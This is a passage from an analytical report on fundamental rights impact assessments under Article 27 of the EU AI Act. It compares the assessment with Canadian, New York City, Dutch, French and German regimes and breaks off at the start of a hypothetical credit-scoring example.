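*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a more demanding assessment method, written for researchers who apply for EU funding for projects that use AI. The document is dated May 2026 and "does not constitute official EU guidance". Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but did the research in early 2024, and Rijo notes that the text does not mention the Omnibus.

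For each right the system may affect, the researcher rates the risk as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. These criteria resemble those for severity in the UN Guiding Principles. The method uses no numbers and does not average across rights.

The ban on averaging prevents low risks to some rights from hiding a very high risk to another. Suppose a bank rates its scoring system low for privacy, low for data protection, medium for consumer protection and very high for non-discrimination, because the system rejects far more migrants than their repayment records justify. If the bank turned these levels into scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the average would be 2, or "medium". With separate ratings, readers can see the very high risk and ask what the bank did about it.

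A researcher using the method can still be wrong or too lenient on the project, since the researcher chooses the levels. Some French companies lowered their risk rankings by giving themselves credit for precautions, and an assessor could do the same with words as easily as with numbers. But somebody can check a rating of "low" for discrimination against the refusal figures, whereas a statement like "errors and bias are possible" can never be wrong.

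The setting also differs from Article 27's, which may matter more than the scale. Mantelero's text includes a checklist for the ethics experts who review funding applications, under which they should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. These experts can question the researcher before the project is funded. A bank or city that uses Article 27's template has no guarantee that anyone will read its assessment.

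Similar methods are also reaching deployers. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Article 27 does not prevent a deployer from using such a tool and then summarising the result in the official template, but it does not require this either.

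### Consultation and publication

Deployers do not have to consult anyone. Under recital 96, in the Act's preamble, they "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it creates no duty of its own. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, builds a voluntary participatory procedure for deployers on this recital.

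Deployers do not have to publish the assessment. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in the EU database and include a summary of the findings. The Act sets no length or level of detail for the summary, so "no significant risks identified" might be enough. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section closed to the public and need not include a summary. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use, so an applicant refused by a bank's system can read the assessment only if the bank chooses to publish it.

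The Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, a right to see documents that organisations keep under it. The Omnibus requires them to send their requests to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must answer without undue delay. According to the preamble, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a deployer directly. For a body with no such power, the change adds an intermediary, which EDRi expects to cause delay.

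### Notification and fines

After finishing the assessment, a deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. For banks and insurers, this authority will usually be the financial supervisor, which already knows them and has staff who understand scoring models. Deployers may be exempt from notification when an authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

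Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment, comment on it or reply. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, an organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts if its DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority must then give written advice within a set period if it thinks the plan would break the law. An AI deployer that records a high risk to a right other than data protection can begin using the system on the day it sends the form.

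If a form leads the authority to believe that a system endangers fundamental rights, the authority can still use its general powers to investigate the system and order its correction or withdrawal. This gives a cautious deployer a reason to write less, because a frank account of the danger is grounds for an investigation. Reading the forms also takes staff, and an authority can collect documents without using them, as BAFA's unread company reports show.

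A deployer that skips the assessment may face no fine. Article 99 lists the breaches for which authorities can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In the 2024 text, the list includes the general duties of deployers in Article 26, such as following the instructions for use, but not Article 27. By comparison, an organisation that fails to carry out a required DPIA risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of turnover, so a bank with time for only one of the two documents has a stronger financial reason to complete the DPIA.

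Article 99 also requires member states to set their own penalties, which can include warnings, for operators that breach the Act. National law could therefore penalise a missing assessment, and whether it does may vary by country. Germany was still working on its implementing law in mid-2026, when the Bundestag scheduled a vote on the government's bill for 11 June (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*).

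Even national fines might not apply to most of the organisations Article 27 covers, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. German data protection law already exempts public bodies from fines. They have the widest duty under Article 27, since they must assess nearly every system on the high-risk list.

People who believe that a deployer has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which has to take the complaint into account but need not rule on it. Consumer associations have a stronger option, because the AI Act is on the list of EU laws that they can enforce through collective lawsuits against businesses. An association could in principle sue a bank that scored thousands of customers without an assessment, though it would first have to find out that the assessment was missing. Benefit claimants cannot use this route against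 a city office and would have to challenge its decisions under national law.

### The argument over the design

Supporters of the Omnibus mainly cite the cost of compliance. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and maintain that the amendments do not lower the protection of fundamental rights. Some in industry, according to EDRi, wanted to go further and remove or replace the assessment, but negotiators kept it.

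The complaint about duplication has merit. A bank must already describe its scoring system, its purpose and the people whose data it uses in a DPIA, and copying that description into a second form protects nobody. But these descriptive items, where the overlap is largest, take the least work. The overlap is smallest in the item on specific risks, where the bank would have to analyse refusals by group or talk to people it has refused. Cross-references save the bank some copying but don't reduce the work of analysing specific risks, unless the bank uses them to avoid that analysis.

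Campaigners want a more demanding form. CECU calls for "active and impactful participation" and enough transparency for outsiders to oversee the assessments. EDRi and its partners want deployers to consider power imbalances, working conditions and whether people can challenge an outcome. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but since the Omnibus they must only take measures to support it. EDRi argues that less knowledgeable staff will write worse assessments. The legislature made the change because it thought a strict duty did not suit every organisation, particularly smaller ones.

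The Danish Institute for Human Rights, a national human rights institution, has tried to show that a thorough assessment is workable. It wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* with the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, one of the signatories of EDRi's paper. The guide takes deployers through five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities. It helps officials who want to do the assessment properly, but it provides no way to put pressure on unwilling ones.

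The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) takes a position between the two camps. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, called such assessments "good for business" in a press release (FRA, 2025) and said that simplification is welcome "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". The agency had interviewed providers and deployers in five countries before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

The campaigners' demands differ in how much work they require. Consulting claimants' groups takes time, and a small town may not know whom to ask. Publishing an assessment takes almost no work, apart from blacking out trade secrets and security details. Publication would also make up for part of the missing supervision, since a tenants' association could read the city's form even if no official did. The main argument against it is that deployers might write blander assessments for the public, as some French companies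 did with their vigilance plans. But Article 27 already invites bland answers, and if the form stays private, nobody outside the authority can object to them.

Adding a duty to consult or publish would take another change in the law, which is unlikely so soon after the Omnibus. The template is easier to change. The AI Office cannot make a city consult claimants, but it could add a question to the section on affected groups about whom the city consulted and what they said. A city that had consulted nobody would then have to state that in the template it sends to the authority.

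## Assessments that AI deployers have already carried out

Article 27 does not apply until December 2027, but some organisations have been assessing their algorithms for years. Canada has required federal departments to do so since 2019, and New York City has required employers to obtain bias audits since 2023. The Dutch government recommends that public bodies carry out fundamental rights assessments, and organisations throughout the EU must carry out DPIAs. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment as Human Rights Protection Tool*, a law thesis by Buchynskyi (2026), uses the Canadian and Dutch models as benchmarks for Article 27.

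These assessments have an advantage over supply chain due diligence because the organisation chose the system it is examining and can switch it off. A German retailer has limited influence over a factory in Bangladesh, whereas a city that finds a fault in its benefits software can stop using it. Self-assessment should therefore be more likely to change decisions here than in supply chains, if it changes them at all.

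| Assessment | Who has to do it | Who checks it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions about people | A peer reviewer, for all but the lowest-risk systems | The results, on a government portal |
| Dutch fundamental rights assessment (IAMA, or FRAIA in English) | Nobody by law | Nobody | An entry in a register, if the organisation makes one |
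| New York City's bias audit | Employers that rely heavily on automated tools to hire or promote | An independent auditor | A summary on the employer's website |
| DPIA | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it |

### Employers who decide the law does not cover them

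New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the city's draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

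The audit rests on a simple calculation, which the auditor repeats for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that the tool selects

If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.7 can keep using it as long as the employer publishes the figure. A rejected candidate might, however, use that figure in a discrimination claim.

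An employer first has to decide whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters consider an AI score alongside the CV and the interview can conclude that it is exempt, and it does not have to report this to anyone.

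In early 2024, 155 students checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*, a study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers do not prove that any employer broke the law, because one that had posted nothing might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt or might be ignoring the law. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

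Official enforcement has run into the same difficulty. In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one. The department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

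Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More checks would catch employers that admit to using a tool but have no audit. They would be less effective with employers that believe they are exempt, unless the department also asks how recruiters use the scores.

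New York City's own government has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August on another state audit, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The count alone doesn't show whether agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI.

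Article 27 leaves less to the deployer's judgment. A city office that uses AI to rank housing benefit claims cannot avoid the assessment by giving the AI's score less weight than an official's opinion. But the provider can still decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and the deployer then doesn't have to assess it.

### How much of the Dutch government's AI had been assessed

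The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) shows the effect of a similar incentive within a government. The court, which audits central government, asked 70 organisations for an inventory of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth, according to a 2024 presentation by the court. The 70 organisations reported 433 current or past systems, and had not weighed the opportunities of more than half of these against the risks. Only 5 percent of the systems, or about 22, were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

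These figures make the situation look somewhat worse than it was. About two thirds of the systems mainly improved internal work and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. A tool that transcribes speech for meeting reports, for example, hardly needs a long rights assessment. In addition, 167 of the systems were still experiments.

But the organisations classified their own systems, and they put most of them in the "minimal risk" category. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, warned that "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", since a higher classification brings more requirements. For 35 percent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems were meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal. An organisation that has not checked whether a system works is unlikely to know whether the system treats people fairly.

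The court's figures are from 2024, and the Dutch Algorithm Register has grown since. It held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025, including ones that aren't AI. Ministries then promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Register entries have a field for impact assessments. In February 2026, the entry for a system that supports decisions on short-stay visas listed a DPIA and an IAMA. The field was empty for a tool that warns staff when an email contains sensitive information, though that may be reasonable. The field shows that somebody assessed the visa system, but not what they found or whether they changed anything.

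### How answers become a risk level

Canada has tried to limit this kind of discretion by turning answers into a score. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a long questionnaire about the system, the decision it supports, its data and the people it affects. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels:

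| Level | Score | Expected effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

The department also scores its own precautions, such as consulting people and testing its data. If that score reaches 80 percent of the maximum, the tool reduces the risk score by 15 percent. The final level determines what the department must do, including how much it must explain to applicants and how closely peer reviewers must examine the system.

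A department with a high score takes on further duties, whereas under Article 27 the answers mostly have no consequences. The department must also publish the results before it starts using the system, so an applicants' organisation can dispute a particular answer.

The reduction for precautions is the weak point. Suppose a department wants to automate part of its decisions on a disability benefit, and its answers add up to 55 percent, which is level III. If it gives itself a good score for precautions, the system drops to level II. As first written, the directive required a human to make the final decision at level III but not at level II, so a department could avoid that requirement by reporting that it had taken enough precautions.

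Giving credit for precautions makes some sense, since a department that has tested its data has probably reduced the danger. But the questionnaire mostly checks whether the department took a measure, not whether it worked. French companies lowered their risk rankings in the same way until the Paris court of appeal required them to show the unadjusted risk. Publishing the unreduced level next to the final one would solve much of the problem in Canada.

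Publication also does not show which automated systems lack an assessment. The portal contains only the assessments that departments have completed, so an outsider would need a full list of systems to identify those without one.

The method of the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, separates the two stages. In the software APDCAT released in October 2026, the user first describes the system and selects the rights it may affect. The user then rates the risk to each right and enters measures to reduce it, and the software recalculates the remaining risk. According to Rijo, the user can export the result as a PDF or Word file. If that file shows the ratings from before and after the measures, a reader can see how much risk reduction the organisation attributed to them.

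APDCAT presented the method, which predates the software, to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, after a working group led by Mantelero had used it to assess four real cases. Politecnico di Torino, Mantelero's university, said the cases showed that assessors could streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists. A simpler procedure is useful for a small town with few staff, but the university's finding does not show what happened to the four systems. Later in 2025 an APDCAT official said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the method as a reference.

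The software runs on the user's own computer and makes no remote connections. Organisations are more likely to be frank if they know that the regulator cannot see their drafts. But APDCAT will not learn from the software how many organisations use it or how often they rate their own systems as low risk.

### Fifteen trials in the Netherlands

The Dutch assessment provides the most detailed account of how officials fill in such a form. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. Its four parts cover the reasons for using the algorithm, its data and workings, how officials will use its output, and its effect on fundamental rights. Lawyers, technical staff and policy officials are supposed to answer the questions together, so the form is partly an agenda for discussion.

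*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of trials that the ministry paid for in 2023. The ministry first invited municipalities, but too few applied. It then opened the trials to other public bodies and still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations had no suitable algorithm, some had no internal support for reviewing one, and others lacked staff. Fourteen organisations eventually took part, including the tax administration, the military police and seven municipalities. There were fifteen assessments because The Hague had two. One of the fifteen was still unfinished when the report came out in June 2024.

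Participants were mostly enthusiastic. Sceptics were "positively surprised", and participants said they better understood why colleagues had made certain choices. One said that the assessment had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". External developers joined some sessions, which helped officials understand software they had bought. Several developers complained about the time the assessment took and said they would have to charge the client for it.

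The assessment was supposed to take five hours, usually spread over two or three days, which was enough for some systems but not all. Staff from Rijks ICT Gilde, the government's own IT group, ran about half of the trials and found that the questions often remained superficial. There was rarely time to examine the quality of the data or the performance of the algorithm. The Utrecht team thought the organisation should do this afterwards. Both positions are defensible, but the Utrecht view relies on the organisation doing that work, and nobody went back to check whether it had.

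Participants often didn't know when they had answered a question adequately, because the form sets no standard for an adequate answer. Some had not considered who would receive the completed document or which decision it would inform. They also asked what a citizens' panel would add to the sessions, although the form lists one as a possible participant. Welfare claimants could probably have contributed to an assessment of an algorithm that affects their benefits.

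The assessments also came late, because almost all the organisations brought an algorithm that they had already built or put into use. The assessment could then only check whether they had dealt with the risks. Choosing different data is much easier before a developer has spent a year on the software. Article 27 requires deployers to carry out the assessment before first use, but they could still do so after signing the contract.

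Straatman and colleagues report that some cases raised such serious ethical objections that the organisation had to review them with the people responsible. These objections did not involve fundamental rights, so the form would not automatically have caught them. They emerged because people were discussing the system in person. It is unclear what the organisations decided afterwards. Utrecht University did not, in principle, have access to the completed forms, so Straatman and colleagues could not report how many systems were changed or ended, or how good the written answers were.

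The results probably make the method look better than it is. All the organisations volunteered, which also made it less likely that anyone would bring a controversial system. Utrecht University designed the form, ran many of the sessions, evaluated them and offers a course for trainers. Staff of the Utrecht department that ran the trials also wrote an academic article about them, *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025). Straatman and colleagues do acknowledge the effect of volunteering and report plenty of criticism.

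They also warn that officials who need the form to get permission to use an algorithm may treat it as a "checkbox" and give the answers they think they should. The trials worked largely because people talked freely, with a moderator and without a regulator reading the result. Article 27 makes the assessment a precondition for deployment and sends the result to a regulator, which could weaken the open discussion that participants valued most. But a voluntary assessment reached only fourteen organisations, even with free expert help, and the least careful organisations did not apply.

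### What has changed in the Netherlands since

The childcare benefits scandal gave the Netherlands a strong reason to take these assessments seriously. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and its risk-scoring algorithm became part of the controversy. In March 2023 the government promised the Senate that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of AI.

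The assessment remained optional. In *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025), a letter to the Senate, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations explains that central government agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using the IAMA or something similar. The ministry recommends the IAMA and encourages organisations to publish the results. It promised to tell the Senate by the end of 2026 whether it would make an assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm. A new version of the form, published in February 2026, uses icons to mark the questions that correspond to Article 27. A Dutch city that uses it will therefore already have answered much of the European template.

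In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) studied tools that select which applications or files officials should check. They sent a questionnaire to 86 public service bodies, received 36 complete responses and held group interviews with eleven organisations. In general, these bodies had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when developing and managing their tools. Some were still compiling a list of the tools they used.

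All eleven interviewed organisations reviewed their tools periodically. Some checked only that the software worked technically, while others asked whether the tool still served its purpose and needed to be changed or dropped. Many saw no connection between the tool's selection of a file and the later decision, because an official examines each file on its merits. But even if officials judge every file fairly, a group that the tool selects more often will be checked more often, and more checks uncover more mistakes. Drouen and colleagues could not rule out that some of the older tools select certain people more often.

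With so few answers, these results are only indicative, and the researchers did not examine the tools in use. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations still accepted the main point in its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (June 2026), which said that organisations had taken first steps to test for discrimination but had not yet made this a regular part of their work. The ministry is helping to develop a statistical scan and a technical standard for such tests. It also noted that the interviewed organisations do not mention in their decisions that a risk tool had selected the file. A person whose benefit application an official has checked twice therefore has no reason to suspect that an algorithm selected it, let alone to challenge the algorithm.

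### Assessments that stop at data protection

DPIAs are the largest source of experience with mandatory assessments in the EU, where organisations have had to do them since 2018. The duty seems to have made organisations pay attention to privacy. A participant in the Dutch trials recalled that "no one was thinking about privacy before" and expected the rights assessment to have a similar effect.

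Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that the change is incomplete. Seven years after the data protection rules took effect, Drouen and colleagues' first recommendation was that public bodies get their basic privacy governance in order. In the trials, the vast majority of organisations found it redundant to do both a DPIA and a rights assessment because the questions often overlap. Straatman and colleagues recommended merging the two, which is close to what the Omnibus now allows.

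Merging them risks letting data protection crowd out everything else, and FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the best evidence that it already does. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, 26 with organisations that develop or use AI in asylum, education, employment, policing or public benefits, and 12 with experts. None of the organisations assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

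Some assessments were little more than assumptions. A user of an AI system that finds information about asylum seekers' countries of origin called it an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the right to asylum. A company that develops hiring software held quarterly meetings to question its own test data, which it regarded as risk management but had never called that. Such meetings may do more good than a completed form, but outsiders cannot check them.

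The agency also asked which rights the systems might affect. In public benefits, five of the eight developers and users mentioned discrimination and five mentioned privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security, although one referred to loss of income. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

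The consequences are clearest in asylum. One company sells software that detects a speaker's dialect, which authorities can use to check where an applicant comes from. Its representative saw no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that the result might influence the asylum decision. An expert explained that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. The company could have missed this risk even with flawless data protection.

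The interviews also show that some organisations can learn little about a system after they start using it. One organisation uses AI to find security-related information in asylum interviews and passes it on to the security authorities, which never report back on whether it was useful or accurate. Two users of the country information system said that applicants are not told about it, and one added that an appeal therefore cannot address the use of AI. Whatever the assessments contained, measurement was impossible in the first case and challenge in the second, and both are tests of substantive compliance.

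FRA does not present its sample as representative. It struggled to find interviewees, perhaps because organisations were nervous about the new law, and those who agreed to talk may well have been more confident in their practices than the rest. Some lack of structure is understandable, since the interviewees had no official template and several said they needed one. But FRA had found the same focus on data protection in 2020. Since then it has seen more awareness of discrimination, which has not necessarily led to better assessments or countermeasures.

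An expert whose organisation assesses AI systems for clients said that many ask for a rights check even when the law does not require one. The organisation has a simplified model that covers 50 rights and quickly excludes those that a system cannot affect. A developer, by contrast, said that customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights to justify internal guidelines. Both are probably right about their own customers, but clients who pay to have their AI assessed are a self-selected group.

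### Systems that changed and systems that ended

Documented cases in which an assessment changed a system are rare. The clearest example in FRA's interviews is an employer that uses AI to assess job applicants. It realised that an applicant's address can reveal social class, so it removed addresses from the data and used the distance to the workplace instead. The software can still take account of a long commute without using the applicant's neighbourhood. Distance may also disadvantage people who cannot afford to live near the workplace, so the employer would need to compare results before and after the change to know whether it helped.

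An education company went further and built its training data from scratch to include more people from under-represented groups. It said its competitors did not usually do this. Both organisations acted because they understood a specific way their system could treat people unfairly, not because a form required it. A deployer needs the same kind of understanding to answer Article 27's question about specific risks properly.

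Another employer measured gender and age bias in its system. Its staff became more aware of the problem, but the exercise did not lead to any new process, measure or policy. The employer completed the part of the work that Article 27 requires without taking the further steps that would have helped applicants.

Many of the organisations relied on human oversight as their main safeguard. They often could not say why they had chosen a safeguard or whether anyone had tested how well it worked. Human oversight is a common answer because it takes little effort to write down and an official is usually involved anyway. It protects people only if that official has the time and confidence to disagree with the system. One of the better ideas in the interviews was to have the system deliberately flag more false positives, so that staff get used to overruling it.

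AI systems also end for reasons unrelated to rights, which will make it harder to judge the effect of Article 27. Of the 433 systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted, 141 had been terminated by 2024. According to the organisations, 82 of those had worked as well as expected or better, and were ended for reasons such as a lack of capacity to develop them further. If a third of the systems assessed under Article 27 are terminated within a few years, the assessments may not be the cause. Showing that they were would require comparing assessed systems with similar ones not subject to the duty, or finding a record that a system was ended because of a risk to rights.

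## Which lessons carry over to AI deployers

Few of the assessments that organisations have made of their AI systems record a changed decision. Predictions about Article 27 therefore rely heavily on the French and German laws, which have a longer history. How far their lessons apply depends on how similar the three laws are, and on how much a bank or a city using AI resembles a multinational with thousands of suppliers.

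### The three laws side by side

| | French vigilance law | German supply chain act | Article 27 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses** | The company | The company | The deployer, partly from the provider's information |
| **Consultation** | A duty to work on the alert mechanism with unions; otherwise only encouraged | No set procedure for consulting affected people | No duty |
| **Publication** | The plan, and a yearly report on carrying it out | A yearly report, which BAFA no longer accepts | No duty; most public authorities register a summary |
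| **Outside challenge** | Formal notice, then a lawsuit | Complaint to BAFA | Complaint to the authority, which need not rule on it; consumer associations can sue businesses |
| **Supervisor** | None | BAFA | The market surveillance authority |
| **Sanction** | Court orders, daily penalties, damages | Fines of up to 2 percent of turnover, now only for "massive" violations | No fine in the Act's own list; national law may add one |
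| **Measuring results** | A duty to evaluate whether measures work | A yearly review of whether measures work | Nothing in Article 27; a general duty to monitor the system |

There is strong evidence that organisations told to assess themselves produce the documents, because campaigners, business associations and researchers found this in both countries. There is much less evidence that these organisations discover dangers they did not already know about, and most of it comes from single cases, such as the German car parts supplier that found out about its Nepalese workers' recruitment fees. AI deployers may also disagree on what they have to assess. In FRA's interviews, people talking about the same system sometimes disagreed on whether it was high-risk. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only if independent bodies with enough money and expertise oversee it.

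French companies seldom consulted anyone on their risk maps, where the law only encourages consultation, and La Poste lost in court over the one part of the plan where consultation is required. Few deployers are likely to consult anyone under Article 27. It is less clear whether consultation improves assessments, because the German companies that reported both consulting people and checking their predictions may simply disclose more than others.

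Nearly everything outsiders know about the two older laws comes from documents that companies had to publish or file. The evidence that publication makes scrutiny possible is therefore very strong, but the evidence that it improves conduct without further pressure is weak. Shift's comparison of French companies had no control group, and the main finding in favour of publication comes from a Californian disclosure law. Article 27 differs most from the older laws in not requiring deployers to publish their assessments. Allowing deployers to copy from their DPIAs does not help, because, as ECNL's *AI Omnibus* points out, organisations do not have to publish those either.

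The French judgments are reliable evidence of what a lawsuit can do, but courts have ruled on the substance only three times. Outsiders who have a company's published plan can make the company complete it, but they cannot make a judge choose the company's measures. Article 27 of the AI Act gives them no published document to start from. However, people have a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the listed high-risk systems, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the law. A refused borrower could use that right to learn that her short credit history counted against her, but not whether the model refuses people like her more often than others.

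We cannot know what heavy fines would have achieved in Germany, because BAFA hardly used its powers. Importers reacted to a leaked draft, and some companies halted measures when politicians attacked the German act, which is moderate evidence that companies respond to the enforcement they expect. Deployers have little reason to expect much enforcement under Article 27. Some supervisors will also be short of staff. The AI Act makes data protection authorities responsible for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts, and FRA reported in 2024 that some of these authorities already struggled to find the resources for their duties.

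Both older laws require companies to evaluate their measures, but most companies did not do it properly. The French plans, the La Poste ruling and the German reports all support this finding, so it is one of the firmest. It suggests that even a duty to evaluate would not have been enough to make AI deployers do so, though evaluation is much easier for them than for a company with factories on another continent.

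### Advantages of AI deployers

AI deployers can consult affected people at little cost because they already know who many of them are. A bank has the address of everyone it refuses, and a city can write to every benefit claimant, whereas a clothing retailer may not know which factories sew its shirts. Some affected people will be afraid to criticise an office that decides on their rent, much as factory workers fear losing their jobs if they complain. Others never apply because they expect a refusal, so they will not appear in the deployer's records.

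Much of the harm shows up in those records, and a bank can compare refusals by age or postcode in an afternoon. The Act helps a little by requiring deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a city, because a family may still be appealing a refused benefit when the city deletes the log.

Some comparisons need information that organisations usually avoid collecting, such as ethnic origin. The Omnibus now allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias, if no other data will do and if they protect it and delete it afterwards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official name, explains that deployers' own actions can also cause bias. But the new article, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), does not require deployers to look for it.

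Fundamental rights bind public bodies directly, whereas a supplier's worker in Pakistan usually has no comparable claim against a German retailer. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies. A city may assess a system more thoroughly than the Act requires, assess systems the article does not cover, or decide not to use AI at all. In Gill-Pedro's view, a provider that loses a sale this way cannot challenge the decision under the EU's internal market rules. Member states, by contrast, can add very little to providers' duties, because the Act harmonises them fully.

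This is one scholar's reading, and a court might see it differently. A conscientious city could use it as a good answer to a vendor's lawyers, but it would not stop a city from doing the minimum. The Dutch tax authority also had to respect fundamental rights throughout the childcare benefits scandal.

Having financial supervisors oversee banks and insurers is an advantage over the French system and probably over the German one. However, the Act treats a bank as meeting its duty to monitor its AI system if it follows the internal governance rules of financial services law, which exist mainly to keep banks financially sound. A model that turns away too many reliable customers costs a bank some profit but does not threaten its survival, so a supervisor checking for soundness could easily overlook it.

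### Disadvantages of AI deployers

Neither the provider, which knows how the system works, nor the deployer, which knows whom it affects, can do the whole analysis alone. One provider of asylum software told FRA that its developers cannot check whether the system's results correlate with protected characteristics, because they have no access to the data from its use. The authority using the software has that data but did not build the system. Article 27 requires only the deployer to write the assessment. German companies that relied on their suppliers' questionnaire answers had a similar problem.

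A deployer that finds a fault may also hesitate to repair it. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on much heavier duties. Most deployers will have to ask the vendor to make the change, and a small customer may have to wait.

Article 27 also has worse timing than the French and German laws. Those laws make companies assess their risks repeatedly, while Article 27 applies to the first use, before the deployer has seen the system make a real decision. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), organisations should track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the context. That would be far stricter than Article 27's update rule.

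Many deployers are small. The German act now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees, but Article 27 covers public bodies of any size, including a town with a few dozen officials. UN Global Compact Network Germany found that, in the German reports, companies with 3,000 to 10,000 employees averaged 18.5 percent for effectiveness on risk analysis, compared with 28.6 percent for those with more than 50,000. The study included no companies with fewer than 3,000 employees, so it is not direct evidence of how a small town would do, but there is little reason to expect better.

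Reusing an assessment could help such a town if it shared the cost of one thorough assessment with other towns that buy the same software. But each town's claimants and procedures differ, and adopting whatever the vendor supplies is cheaper still.

Language models make formal compliance easier for everyone. French companies had to move their old social reporting under the new headings by hand. An AI deployer can give a model the provider's manual and its own DPIA and get fluent answers to the six required questions in a minute, with a plausible risk for every affected group. Authorities will learn even less than before from a document's length and polish.

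A language model can't accurately report a bank's refusal rates unless somebody gives it the bank's records. With those records, it can compare refusal rates between groups as easily as it can write the text of the assessment. The effect of language models on these assessments therefore depends partly on whether the AI Office's template requires figures. If it does, authorities will have to request the underlying records from some deployers, because a model can also make up figures.

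### An invented example: one credit model, two assessments

In this hypothetical example, a bank plans to buy a model to score its 40,000 consumer loan applications a year. It tests the model on a past year's applications, 30,000 from the country's nationals and 10,000 from foreign nationals. The model approves 60 percent of the nationals (18,000 people) and 45 percent of the foreign nationals (4,500 people).

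The example assumes that the Act covers the model, which a bank might dispute. Many credit models use logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. FRA warns that a narrow reading of the Act's definition of AI could exclude such systems even though they can discriminate.

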